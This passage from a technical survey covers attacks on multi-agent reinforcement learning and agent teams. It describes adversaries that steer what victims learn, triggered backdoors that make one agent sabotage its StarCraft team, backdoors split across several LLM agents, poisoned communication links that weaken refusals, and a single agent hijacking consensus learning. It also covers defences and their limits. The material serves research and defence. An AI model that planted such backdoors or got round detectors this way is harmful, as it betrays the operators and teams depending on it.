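Lu and colleagues' other proposition concerns learners that are guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Adding the message f(s) to the state produces another Markov decision process with the same transitions and rewards. The learner will therefore still reach an optimal policy, with a return as high as it would get without the messages, though the adversary may slow its learning.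 Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning have no such guarantee.

### How the adversary trains

Training has two loops. In the inner loop, a victim starts from random parameters and trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The outer loop changes the adversary's parameters, but only between the victim's complete training runs.

The outer loop uses evolution strategies, which need no gradients from the victim. It makes many slightly different copies of the adversary, trains new victims alongside each copy, and scores the copy by how little reward its victims earned over their whole training. It then moves the adversary's parameters towards those of the best-scoring copies. The algorithm can also train an ally, by scoring copies on how much reward the victims earned.

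The adversary has no access to a victim's internals, but it has to train against a huge number of victims. For Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million victims, which took two hours on four GPUs. A real attacker would need a good simulation of the victim's task and learning algorithm.

### What happened to the victims

Besides Cartpole, the tasks were Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), Reacher (moving a robot arm to a target) and a simplified version of the video game *Breakout*. The messages were smaller than the state. In Cartpole the adversary appended two numbers to the four that describe the state, and in *Breakout* it appended 32 numbers to the 400 that do.

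Victims that trained with the adversary did far worse than those that received only zeros or the output of a random fixed function. The ally helped its victims learn faster. These results come from ten victims per condition but only one adversary and one ally, so they show little about how reliably the outer loop produces a good attacker.

Lu and colleagues suspected that the messages caused learning from different parts of an episode to interfere. To check this in Cartpole, they split each victim's experience into ten groups by time step and compared the parameter updates each group would cause. Updates from early in an episode worked against those from the end with the adversary, but the two were positively correlated with the ally.

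They also tried an adversary that kept learning while the victim trained. Although this adversary could change its messages during the run and train directly against the victim's current policy, it did less harm, because the victim learned to ignore the channel. Jaques and colleagues' argument therefore held against this adversary but failed against one whose messages were optimised over the victim's whole training.

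### Control after training

An adversary can also use the training period to prepare a victim for later control. It uses one message function while the victim trains and another at test time, and the outer loop optimises both together for a goal the adversary chooses. In Reacher, for example, the victim learns to move the arm to a blue circle, but the adversary wants the arm to go to a yellow one.

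The test-time adversary gets only one attempt, against a victim it has not encountered before, but in Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher it did nearly as well as an agent that Lu and colleagues trained to pursue the adversary's goal directly.

How much control an adversary could gain depended on the messages victims received during training. In Reacher, when victims had trained with random messages, even an adversary trained against the finished victim could not gain full control. In Pendulum, the learned training messages made ten separately trained victims respond strongly and almost identically to later messages, so a single test-time adversary could control victims it had never encountered.

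The proof for lookup tables doesn't fully cover this case. If the sender switches to messages that never came up in training, the victim has only untrained entries for them and acts as it did before training. The sender could disable the victim this way, but it could not have prepared those entries in advance.

### What is unknown for teams

All of these victims learned alone. They also saw the full state, so unlike agents in a team that depends on messages, they could ignore the channel without doing worse. The propositions assume that the environment stays the same during training, but in a team the other agents are learning too. Lu and colleagues' experiments leave open whether one sender could shape several listeners at once, and whether honest senders would weaken the effect or spread it.

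*Opponent shaping* means influencing how another agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) concludes that the shaping agent must be able to observe, at least indirectly, how the other agent learns across episodes. Lu and colleagues' adversary gets this information from its millions of practice runs. An attacker that joined a team only once would have to simulate the team's training beforehand.

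Lu and colleagues suggest removing inputs that outsiders might control and watching for unusual inputs at test time. Removing inputs is of limited use to a team that needs its message channel.

### One planted agent that brings down a team

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger can be an agent's movements rather than a message. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in agents for two-player competitive games. When the opponent triggered a backdoor with its own movements, the victim's win rate dropped by 17 to 37 per cent.

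Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted a backdoor in one member of a team of eight trained agents fighting eight enemy units in *StarCraft*. The trigger is an enemy unit moving west, east, west and east at set distances from the backdoored agent. The agent's network has a memory, so it can recognise a pattern spread over several time steps, none of which looks suspicious alone.

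To plant the backdoor, the attacker retrains one agent and leaves its team-mates' policies frozen. The trigger appears in 5 per cent of training episodes. For 20 time steps after it, the planted agent's reward becomes

r = (1 − λ)(R_max + R_min − R) + λI,

where R is the team's normal reward, and R_max and R_min are its largest and smallest possible values. The first term rewards the agent for hurting the team. The second, I, counts the team-mates whose next action changes because of what the planted agent did, scaled to the same range as R. The weight λ sets the balance between them. To compute I, the simulator runs each step twice, once with the action a normal agent would take and once with the planted agent's action. I resembles the influence bonus that Jaques and colleagues used to encourage communication, but here the aim is disruption.

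With VDN, an algorithm that adds up the agents' individual value estimates to get one for the team, the trigger cut the team's win rate from 95.6 per cent to about 8 per cent. This relative fall of 91.6 per cent is the attack success rate. Without the trigger, the win rate was about 92 per cent, a relative fall of only 3.7 per cent. The attack success rate was 13.2 per cent with only the influence term and 79.1 per cent with only the reversed reward. Changing what team-mates do therefore does little damage unless the planted agent is also rewarded for making the team lose.

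After the trigger, the planted agent left the main fight but stayed within sight of its team-mates. Some team-mates moved to bad positions or stopped attacking, and the team no longer concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time. The agents had no message channel, so the attack worked entirely through the planted agent observing the enemy's movements and its team-mates observing how it behaved.

In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended this attack and gave the planted agent a more specific goal. They searched recorded games for the observations that followed the team's lowest reward, then rewarded the planted agent for bringing its team-mates' observations closer to those. The table shows the team's win rate in per cent, without and with the trigger, on three *StarCraft* maps. QMIX combines the agents' value estimates more flexibly than VDN does, and MAPPO trains the agents with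 a shared critic.

| Team | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 93.7 → 3.1 | 93.5 → 4.6 | 91.6 → 18.4 |
| 3 agents | 95.5 → 0 | 95.2 → 0 | 94.1 → 13.2 |
| 5 agents, two unit types | 93.6 → 4.3 | 92.8 → 1.9 | 90.8 → 16.7 |

Teams without a planted agent won 95 to 98 per cent of their games. MAPPO teams resisted the attack a little better, but their win rate without the trigger fell further, by up to about 7 percentage points, which an operator might notice.

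In a pursuit game, the damage continued after the attack period ended because the planted agent had led its team-mates to places from which they could not quickly catch their targets. *BLAST* also relies only on observed behaviour. A planted agent in a team that communicates could presumably also send false messages, but neither study tested this.

### A backdoor assembled from several agents' policies

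Some agents learn separately and regularly share their policies. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, study a system in which the agents average the policies they share:

π(a | s) = (1/N) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s),

where N is the number of agents. Several malicious agents each hide one part of a backdoor in their own policies, and honest agents assemble the whole when they compute the average. The attack therefore travels through shared policies, with no need for false messages about the world.

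For example, one attacker trains in a maze where an obstacle covers the left half of the shortest path, and another trains where an obstacle covers the right half. Each attacker can still get past, so its policy looks nearly normal. An honest agent that learns from both behaves as if the path were fully blocked and takes a longer route, even though its own maze has no obstacle.

Gao and colleagues also split triggers between attackers in *Breakout* and *Seaquest*. Scores fell sharply when the trigger appeared, about as much as with an ordinary backdoor from a single source. They argue that the separate parts are harder to detect, but in the games they measured only scores, not whether the parts were harder to detect. They leave defences to future work.

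Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof shows that the gap between the assembled policy and the intended backdoor is at most 2LB, which doesn't justify the theorem's wording that the policy can "accurately approximate" the backdoor. Here L limits how sharply the policy can change between similar states, and B limits the size of the states the agent perceives. The bound doesn't shrink with more training or more attackers. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on the measure used to define L, so the bound rules nothing out when LB is 1 or more. The evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

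False reward estimates can also spread through averaging, as the next section explains.

### Backdoors and poisoned data in message channels

The clearest cases of backdoors that spread through messages involve language models. Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, trained planted agents to include a subtle cue in otherwise plausible messages and to attack only after seeing cues from enough different peers. Eight agents discussed questions over three rounds and then voted. When the threshold was three peers, a group with three planted agents scored 0.76 on one set of questions, the same as a clean group, because each planted agent could see cues from only two others. With a fourth planted agent, accuracy fell to zero. Four cues from a single sender had no effect. Testing these agents one at a time, or three together, would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

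Attackers can also split a backdoor across agents' software tools. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Collaborative Shadows*, with a success rate above 95 per cent. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that checking individual steps is the wrong way to detect an attack spread over a whole run.

Poisoned training data can corrupt a learned channel without any trigger. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained links that convert one language model's internal states into input for another, and kept the models frozen. When harmful examples made up about 10 per cent of the training data, the system's score for complying with harmful requests rose from 27.9 to 58.2 out of 100. Tests of the individual models would not detect this, because only the links had changed.

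Even harmless training data made the links less safe than text. In a system of two agents, the same score was 4.4 with text messages and 31.1 with links trained on ordinary tasks. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that this training rewarded completing tasks but not preserving refusals. Nobody has run the same experiment on a MARL team, but the channel is similar to DIAL's because training error passes back through the listener to adjust what it receives.

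### Detecting and removing the damage

Fang and colleagues tried three existing detection methods on *BLAST*. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned samples that stand out in a network's internal activity, but neither could separate them from the clean ones. BIRD tries to reconstruct the trigger and checks whether the reward drops while the trigger is present. It detected only two of nine planted models, because the planted agent starts its attack after the trigger has ended.

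Checking the training rewards for tampering would not catch every backdoor either. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't change the reward function. If the agent sees the trigger and doesn't choose the attacker's preferred action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones. The agent can avoid this by learning to choose the preferred action when it sees the trigger.

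Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, don't look for the trigger at all. They measure how far an agent's action probabilities depart from those in clean runs. For a single agent, the score at each step is

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If the score stays too high for five steps in a row, the system starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with typical ones from clean runs. The team version follows the same principle.

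Against an earlier backdoor with a visual trigger, BehaviorGuard raised a QMIX team's win rate from 21.9 to 96.9 per cent, close to the 99.1 per cent of an unattacked team. With triggers similar to those in *BLAST*, it restored about 95 per cent of the lost performance, compared with 82 per cent for BIRD and 84 per cent for SHINE, another method that reconstructs triggers. BIRD's score here isn't comparable with its poor result against *BLAST*, because that test counted detected models rather than measuring recovered performance.

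BehaviorGuard needs trustworthy records of normal behaviour, and an operator who got the whole team from an untrusted supplier may not have them. New opponents or updated policies may also require fresh records.

Xiao and colleagues built a similar defence for language models, called LATTE. It checks how an agent's internal state changes after it reads its peers' messages, and blocks suspicious replies before the other agents see them. LATTE restored accuracy from almost zero to between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the question set, but it must learn from clean conversations and have access to the models' internal states. Huzaifa and colleagues repaired their corrupted links by retraining them to avoid harmful answers while still completing ordinary tasks. This substantially reduced harmful compliance after every attack they tried, without changing the models.

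Neither BehaviorGuard nor LATTE has a guarantee against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could train a backdoor to stay close to normal behaviour, and Yu and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

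## One agent steering what a whole network learns

In consensus learning, agents share parameter estimates as they train. An attacker inside the network can take over the learning just by skipping one step of the procedure, with no hidden trigger or specially optimised messages.

### How consensus learning works

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard method. It was intended for vehicles, power grids and mobile sensor networks, where a central controller may not exist or may cost too much to install. Every agent sees the full state of the environment and everyone's actions, but only its own reward, which it does not share. The goal is to maximise the average of all the agents' rewards, so each agent must estimate a quantity it cannot observe.

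Agent i keeps three sets of parameters. With λᵢ it predicts the team's average reward, r̂, for the current state and actions. With vᵢ it predicts V(s), the discounted team reward to expect from state s onwards. The third set, θᵢ, determines its policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes the new state s′ and receives its private reward rᵢ.
2. It adjusts both estimates to fit its own reward better. The error in the value estimate is δᵢ = rᵢ + γV(s′) − V(s), and the error in the reward estimate is rᵢ − r̂. The agent corrects a small fraction of each, the step size α.
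3. It sends the adjusted λᵢ and vᵢ to its neighbours, then replaces its own with a weighted average of its own and theirs.
4. It updates its policy with Δᵢ = r̂ + γV(s′) − V(s). If Δᵢ is positive, the action it took becomes more likely.

Each agent uses its private reward only in step 2. Its policy responds to the estimate r̂, which depends on what its neighbours have sent. Step 2 pulls each agent's estimates towards its own reward, and the averaging in step 3 balances these pulls. The policies change more slowly than the estimates, so the estimates have time to adjust.

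These messages are easier to interpret than a learned code because λ and v have known meanings. A neighbour still can't check them, since it doesn't know the reward used to compute them. Zhang and colleagues listed robustness against malicious attacks among the method's advantages over a central controller. Removing the controller removes an obvious target, but it also gives every agent a way to influence what all the others learn.

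### Averaging with an agent that never moves

Suppose five agents each hold one number, and every agent can communicate with every other. The first holds 10 and the others hold 0. In each round, an agent replaces its number with the average of all five. The table shows the number that each of the other four holds.

| Round | Everyone averages | Agent 1 never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
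| 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.93 |
| 20 | 2 | 9.88 |

If every agent averages, they settle at 2, the true average. If agent 1 keeps sending 10, the others close a fifth of the remaining gap each round and end up at 10.

This happens because agent 1's number gets more weight than the others. When all five agents average, each old number contributes a fifth of its value to each of the five new ones, so the total stays at 10. When agent 1 never updates, it keeps its full number and still contributes a fifth of it to each of the other four. Its number therefore counts 1.8 times in the new total, while every other number counts 0.8 times. The total rises to 18 after one round and 24.4 after two.

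In real training, the honest agents also keep learning from their own rewards, which pulls them back. Say the numbers are estimates of the team's reward, the four honest agents always receive 0, and each corrects a fraction α of its error before averaging. They then settle at

10 / (1 + 4α),

which is about 7.1 for α = 0.1 and 9.6 for α = 0.01. Proofs that consensus learning converges require α to shrink towards zero, so that random noise averages out. The averaging weights do not shrink, so in the end the honest agents' own rewards have no influence at all.

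A large network that keeps α constant would be harder to steer. With 100 agents and α = 0.01, the honest agents would settle at about 5, but the first agent could compensate by sending 20 instead of 10.

### One adversary's reward becomes everyone's objective

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, proves that the full algorithm fails in the same way. The adversary follows the procedure except that it never averages. It can choose any bounded reward function.

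Without an attack, and while the policies stay fixed, every agent's λ converges to the solution of

Fᵀ D (R̄ − Fλ) = 0.

Here R̄ lists the team's average reward for every combination of state and actions, F lists the features that the agents use to describe each combination, and D weights the combinations by how often they occur. The solution is the best linear fit to the average reward. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta prove that with the adversary present, every agent's λ converges with probability 1 to the solution of

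Fᵀ D (Rⱼ − Fλ) = 0,

where Rⱼ is the adversary's own reward. The same substitution occurs in the equation for v. Nothing about the honest agents' rewards remains in either estimate.

The proof has the same structure as the example with five numbers. The estimates stay bounded. The adversary ignores its neighbours, so it learns as a lone agent would and converges to estimates that fit its own reward. Averaging then removes all disagreement between the agents, and since it doesn't change the adversary's estimates, the others must converge to them.

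A second theorem shows that each agent's policy converges to a point where no small change would improve the objective according to these estimates. Apart from errors in the linear fit, the whole network therefore reaches a local optimum of the adversary's objective.

The theorems assume exactly one adversary, linear estimates built from features that all agents share, and a network that is connected on average over time. The adversary sends the same values to all its neighbours. *Optimization under Attack* (Aldawsari and Pournaras, 2025) calls such an agent malicious and reserves "Byzantine" for one that can send different values to different neighbours. The takeover therefore works even for the weaker of these two kinds of adversary. It could also happen by accident, for example if an agent's receiver failed while its transmitter kept working.

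Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta tested the attack with five fully connected agents on a 6-by-6 grid. Each agent had a target cell, and at every step it lost reward equal to its distance from the target plus the number of agents it collided with. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their targets. When one of the five was an adversary, it was the only agent to reach its target. Its reward depended on its own position and collisions, so estimates fitted to that reward contained no information about where the other four should go.

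The honest agents' reward estimates still converged, though more slowly, so an operator who checked only for convergence would have had little warning of the attack. These agents used neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, so the simulation suggests that the attack is not limited to linear estimates. However, the simulation used only one small task, and the adversary's objective did not require the other agents to do anything complicated.

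### Trimmed averaging

The usual defence is for each agent to discard extreme values before it averages. The agent assumes there are at most F attackers. From the values it receives, it drops up to F of the highest that are above its own and up to F of the lowest that are below, then averages the rest with its own. This is a fixed rule, unlike the message filters that some teams learn for use after training.

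In the example with five numbers and F = 1, an honest agent at 0 receives one 10 and three 0s. It drops the 10, finds nothing below its own value to drop, and stays at 0, so the attack has no effect.

The rule would do the same to an honest agent with an unusual reward. Suppose agent 1 holds 10 because its reward really is 10, and it trims and averages like everyone else. The other agents discard its value and stay at 0. Agent 1 drops one of the four 0s it receives and averages the rest with its own value, so it moves to 2.5, then 0.625, and on towards 0. The team settles at 0 instead of the correct average of 2, and acts as if agent 1's reward did not exist.

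An attacker can also bias the result when the rule discards its value, because that value affects which honest values are discarded. In a simpler version of the rule, every agent drops the F largest and F smallest values regardless of its own. Suppose F = 1 and four honest agents hold 0, 2, 4 and 6, with an average of 3. If the attacker sends 100, the rule drops 100 and 0, and the average of the rest is 4. If it sends −100, the rule drops −100 and 6, and the average is 2. If all four honest agents held 3, the result would be 3 in both cases.

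When agents learn several parameters, the errors can be worse than any single value suggests. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents and two states. In the first state the agents receive 1, 2 and 3, and in the second each receives 4 less. They estimate the team's average with a line and trim its intercept and slope separately. A Byzantine agent sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10. In simulation, the honest agents' estimate for the first state ended up above 3, more than any of them receives there.

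Figura and colleagues therefore trim a different quantity. In a linear model, an honest agent's update moves its parameters by αδφ, where φ is the list of features of the current state. Everyone knows α and φ. Agent i can therefore estimate the error behind the parameters ṽⱼ that agent j has sent:

εᵢⱼ = φ·(ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α‖φ‖²).

If the two agents held the same parameters before the update, the result is exactly δⱼ. Agent i trims and averages these errors, then uses the average in its own update. A Byzantine agent's message therefore counts as a single number for each of the two estimates, however many parameters it sends. In the example with two states, this gave better estimates than trimming each parameter.

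### What the network has to look like

Trimming can split a network. Suppose two groups of agents start from different values, and each agent has only one link to the other group. With F = 1, every agent may discard the only value it receives from the other group, in which case the groups never agree.

To prevent this, the proofs require the network to be robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. An agent may discard up to 2F values, F from above and F from below, so the proofs require (2F + 1)-robustness to ensure that such an agent always keeps at least one value from outside its group.

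Five fully connected agents are 3-robust, which is just enough to withstand one attacker. Withstanding two attackers requires 5-robustness, which takes at least nine agents, even if they are fully connected.

Checking this property is hard because the definition covers every pair of separate groups, and 20 agents can form about 1.7 billion such pairs. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large networks, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Designers can still build networks that are robust by construction, but checking an arbitrary network, or one whose links change as robots move, may be impractical.

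Figura and colleagues prove that if a network is sufficiently robust and has at most F Byzantine agents, the honest agents come to agree and their estimates end up near the correct values. They also prove that the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum for the honest team. The proof for the policies also assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing, but an attacker has no reason to meet that condition.

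The distance is difficult to work out in advance. It grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards and is zero if those rewards are identical, as in the example where all the honest agents held 3. But agents with identical rewards hardly need consensus learning, because each can estimate the team's average from its own reward. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the honest agents' rewards differ most, which is also when consensus learning is most useful.

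The simulations were more encouraging than the theory. Five agents again had to reach targets on a 6 by 6 grid, this time with a neural-network version of the defence. Figura and colleagues ran three attacks, each with one attacker:

- A greedy agent ignored the others' estimates and pursued its own reward.
- A faulty agent sent the same parameters throughout.
- A strategic agent pursued its own reward but sent estimates trained on the negative of the honest agents' average reward.

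Without trimming, the honest agents performed poorly in all three cases, and the strategic agent led them to minimise their own returns. With trimming (F = 1), they learned near-optimal policies every time. When no agent attacked, trimming made almost no difference, so the loss of honest information shown in the small example did not matter here. However, the honest agents' rewards all had the same form and scale. An agent with a very different reward would be a harder test of the method.

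### Why no method can recover the exact average

Better trimming cannot close the remaining gap. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee that honest agents learn their exact average reward if even one agent may be Byzantine. This holds even if all agents can communicate directly and the rewards are deterministic.

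The proof compares two situations in which five agents receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The honest agents' average reward is 3.5 if agent 1 is Byzantine and 2.5 if agent 5 is. In both situations, the Byzantine agent follows the procedure, so agents 2, 3 and 4 receive the same messages. They must therefore reach the same estimate in both, but it can't be both 3.5 and 2.5.

If an agent invents a reward of 5 but otherwise follows the procedure, the others cannot distinguish it from an honest agent whose reward really is 5. So if it hardly matters whether an agent's reward counts, on the grounds that an agent that follows the procedure does no harm, the same argument applies to the agent that invented its reward.

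Hairi and colleagues then set a weaker goal, which is to optimize some weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee that more than N − F honest agents get any weight, where N is the number of honest agents. Suppose five agents have rewards of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5, and one of them may be an attacker. If agent 5 is the attacker, the weighted average must lie between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is the attacker, it must lie between 2 and 5. Only 2 satisfies both, so agent 1's reward must get zero weight even when agent 1 is honest. In the earlier example, trimmed averaging ignored the honest agent with the unusual reward, and this result shows that other methods can't always avoid doing the same.

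Agreement among the honest agents doesn't show that they have learned the right values either. Hairi and colleagues trained ten agents, two of them malicious, with several aggregation rules. One of these, Krum, selects the received set of parameters closest to the others. Under all three attacks, agents using Krum agreed closely with one another but had large errors. Trimmed averaging did best overall, and even under an attack designed against it, its error was comparable to that of ordinary averaging without attackers. The proof for this method covers only models with a single parameter, while the experiment used 40 features. The proof also shows only that the agents come to agree, and the value they agree on may keep changing.

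### Comparing copies that arrive by different routes

Exact learning becomes possible if the attacker can corrupt messages but not agents. In April 2026, Lee and Panagou showed this in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* for agents that keep a table of values with one entry for each state and joint action. They later extended the approach to the method described above, which uses separate policies and estimates.

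They trace the error in earlier defences to two causes. First, a false value within the accepted range still enters the average. Second, because each agent trims separately, agent i may use agent k's value while k discards i's. Some agents' rewards then count more than others'. This is a milder form of the imbalance that let one unmoving agent take over the network of five.

In their method, each agent labels its parameters with its identity and sends them to its neighbours, which pass them on to their own neighbours. An agent therefore receives several copies of the same message, perhaps one directly from the sender and the rest through neighbours they share. It accepts the message only if enough copies are identical.

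Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most F transmissions at each time step, and r routes of one or two steps connect agents i and k. At least r − F correct copies of a value arrive, so the receiving agent accepts a value if at least r − F copies match. At most F copies can carry the same false value, which is too few for acceptance if r is greater than 2F. With F = 1, three routes and two matching copies are enough.

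The network must satisfy a condition that Lee and Panagou call (r, r′)-redundancy, with r′ = r − 2F − 1. Any two agents must be linked, directly or through other agents, by pairs that have at least r routes between them. Any pair with fewer than r routes must have at most r′. This limit stops an attacker from adding just enough forged copies for i to accept k while k rejects i. With F = 1 and r = 3, r′ is zero, so any two agents must have either at least three routes between them or none.

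A computer can check this condition by counting the neighbours that each pair of agents shares. The number of steps is proportional to the cube of the number of agents, so 20 agents require on the order of 8,000 steps.

A simple way to build such a network is to choose r core agents and link each of them to every other agent in the network. With ten agents and F = 1, the three core agents have nine links each, and the other seven can have as few as three.

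Relaying the messages requires a lot of communication. An agent with nine neighbours may have to send each of them nine sets of parameters, for a total of 81 sets per round. Lee and Panagou leave reducing the amount of communication to future work.

On such a network, with linear estimates, Lee and Panagou prove that λ and v converge with probability 1 to the same values they would reach without an attack. The policies converge to the same kind of local optimum as in undisturbed training. The attacker may change its targets and the false values it sends at any time, as long as it corrupts at most F transmissions per step. The proof therefore doesn't need an assumption like the one that Byzantine agents' policies converge.

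They tested the method on ten simulated robots that had to form a circle around a landmark. At each exchange, the attacker randomly chose one or two of agent 1's links and added a positive offset to every parameter sent over them. Training ran for 10,000 episodes and was repeated with five random seeds. The new method matched the reward of an unattacked team, while undefended training, trimmed averaging and a later version of the projection method all settled at lower rewards.

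The match goes beyond what the theorem covers because the robots used small neural networks. The experiment's communication networks were built to satisfy the redundancy condition. The experiment does not show how performance declines if the links fall short of that condition or the attacker exceeds F, and either could happen when robots move out of range.

### An insider that lies about its reward

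The exact guarantee depends on every agent being honest. If one member of the team sends the same false parameters to all its neighbours, and they pass them on faithfully, all the copies match and the other agents accept them. Comparing copies detects a message that was changed on the way, but not one that was false from the start.

The attack by Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta should therefore work unchanged against this defence, because their adversary corrupts no links and sends all its neighbours the same message. A hijacked member could also alter the messages it relays. If it belonged to the core of the ten-agent network, it could corrupt nine links at once, compared with the limits of one or two in the experiments.

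An agent that skips the averaging step leaves evidence, because neighbours that know which messages it received can work out roughly what its next estimates should be. Lee and Panagou mention earlier work on consensus in which agents use messages relayed over two steps to detect and isolate malicious members.

An agent that averages correctly but invents its reward leaves no such evidence, because its messages and actions can both be consistent with the reward it pretends to have. The other agents cannot examine its real reward, which is private. By contrast, in *Hail to the Thief* (2025), computers that train language models together share the answers their models generate, so the other participants can examine them. Defences stopped up to 100 per cent of the attacks, except for one that overloaded the other computers with very long answers.

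Honest agents can limit the damage if they know the plausible range of rewards. Suppose all five agents receive 0, but one of them follows the procedure while pretending to receive 50. The team's estimate of its average reward converges to 10, the same result as when an agent kept sending 10 and never averaged. If everyone knows that rewards lie between 0 and 10, the liar can claim at most 10, and the estimate reaches only 2.

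Figura and colleagues' formula for estimating a neighbour's error could help enforce such a limit, because once the agents agree on their parameters, it also reveals the reward behind each message. But the rewards would then no longer be private, and an estimate that is wrong by 2 could still change which policy looks best.

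## Preventing or steering agreement while a team acts

An attacker can also interfere after training, when the team has to agree on a joint action. The agents exchange proposals for a few rounds and then commit, so one well-timed false message may prevent agreement or steer the team to the wrong decision.

### The generals' problem and its limit

In the Byzantine generals problem, each honest agent starts with a proposal, such as 1 for attack or 0 for retreat. A procedure solves the problem if, whatever messages the traitors send, all honest agents take the same action, and they take the proposed action if they all started with the same proposal.

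Traitors are hard to handle because they can tell different agents different things. Suppose one of three agents is a traitor. Agent A hears "attack" from B, but C reports that B said "retreat". Either B told two stories or C is lying about B, and A can't tell which. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the general result. If all agents can communicate directly, a procedure that guarantees agreement among N agents, B of them traitors, exists if and only if

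N ≥ 3B + 1.

Four agents can therefore withstand one traitor, and ten can withstand three. Reaching exact agreement despite B traitors also takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages. In a network with missing links, B must also be less than half the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network.

Within the limit, a suitable procedure exists, but a learned protocol may not be one. Ordinary cooperative training includes no traitors, so a team well within the limit may still fail.

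Anand and Pappas demonstrated this gap with prompted language models that had not been trained for the task. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In theory they could withstand seven traitors, but with six, none of the ten trials ended in agreement, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Trimming the highest and lowest proposals, as in consensus learning, raised agreement to almost 100 per cent. However, these traitors had pushed towards the ends of the range, where trimming works best. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler traitor could propose values inside the honest range.

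### When only some agents need to agree

Many teams don't need everyone to act. Mao and colleagues define the imperfect Byzantine generals problem for n honest agents and t compromised ones, in which a joint action needs at least k honest participants. An agent is ready if it has observed a chance to act, and only ready agents may do so. A procedure must meet two conditions under any attack:

- Either no honest agent acts, or at least k of them do.
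- If all n honest agents are ready, at least k of them act.

A compromised agent can split a team that decides by counting announcements. Under this rule, every agent announces whether it is ready, and a ready agent acts if enough agents, including itself, have announced that they are ready. Suppose n = 5, t = 1 and k = 3, and the rule requires four "ready" announcements. If three honest agents are ready, the compromised agent can say "ready" to two of them and nothing to the third. Those two count four and act, while the third counts three and holds back. Requiring five doesn't prevent this, because the compromised agent can then split four ready honest agents in the same way.

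Mao and colleagues' procedure uses several rounds and two thresholds. In every round except the last, a ready agent drops out for good if it counts fewer than k + t announcements. In the last round, the remaining agents act if they count at least k. A shared random source decides which round is last, and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

In the example, the thresholds are four and then three:

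| Honest agents ready | What the compromised agent can do |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | Nothing, because they count at most three and drop out at once |
| 3 | Make some of them drop out, or all of them |
| 4 or 5 | Nothing, because they always count at least four and go on to act |

Only a group of three is at risk. If the compromised agent makes one of them drop out, the other two can count at most three. That is too few in an ordinary round, so if one comes next, they drop out too and no harm results. But three is enough in the last round, so if that comes next, the two act alone. The compromised agent therefore has to guess when the last round will come, and it gets only one try.

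Mao and colleagues prove that the chance of such a failure is at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. If every length from one to five rounds were equally likely, the bound would be one in five. A wider range of lengths lowers the risk but takes more time. The proof depends on a random source that the attacker can't predict, since an attacker that knew which round was last would know when to split the group.

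A compromised agent can still prevent action. If exactly three agents are ready and it stays silent, they all count three and give up. The procedure guarantees action only when at least k + t honest agents are ready, so a team of N agents in total can tolerate at most

t = (N − k) / 2

compromised members, rounded down. This approaches half the team when k is small, which is why Mao and colleagues give a limit of up to 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the classical problem. The advantage disappears when the action needs more participants. A team of ten can tolerate four compromised members if two agents must act together, but only two if five must. The classical limit for ten agents is three.

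### Tests against learned communication

Mao and colleagues built this procedure into MARL teams. The agents learned how to move and when to propose a joint action, but the fixed procedure determined whether the action went ahead. The researchers trained the team without attackers, froze it, and then trained attackers to send the most harmful messages they could find. The table shows performance under attack as a percentage of performance without an attack.

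| Task (honest agents, number needed, attackers) | Consensus procedure | Recursive training | AME | ADMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey (4, 2, 1) | 96.1 | 0 | 62.4 | 25.6 |
| Predators and prey (20, 4, 2) | 100 | 16.5 | 100 | 54.1 |
| Reaching a goal together (3, 2, 1) | 96.7 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| *StarCraft*, joint strike (4, 3, 1) | 98.4 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 64.5 |
| *StarCraft*, strike under fire (3, 2, 1) | 51.5 | 6.2 | – | – |

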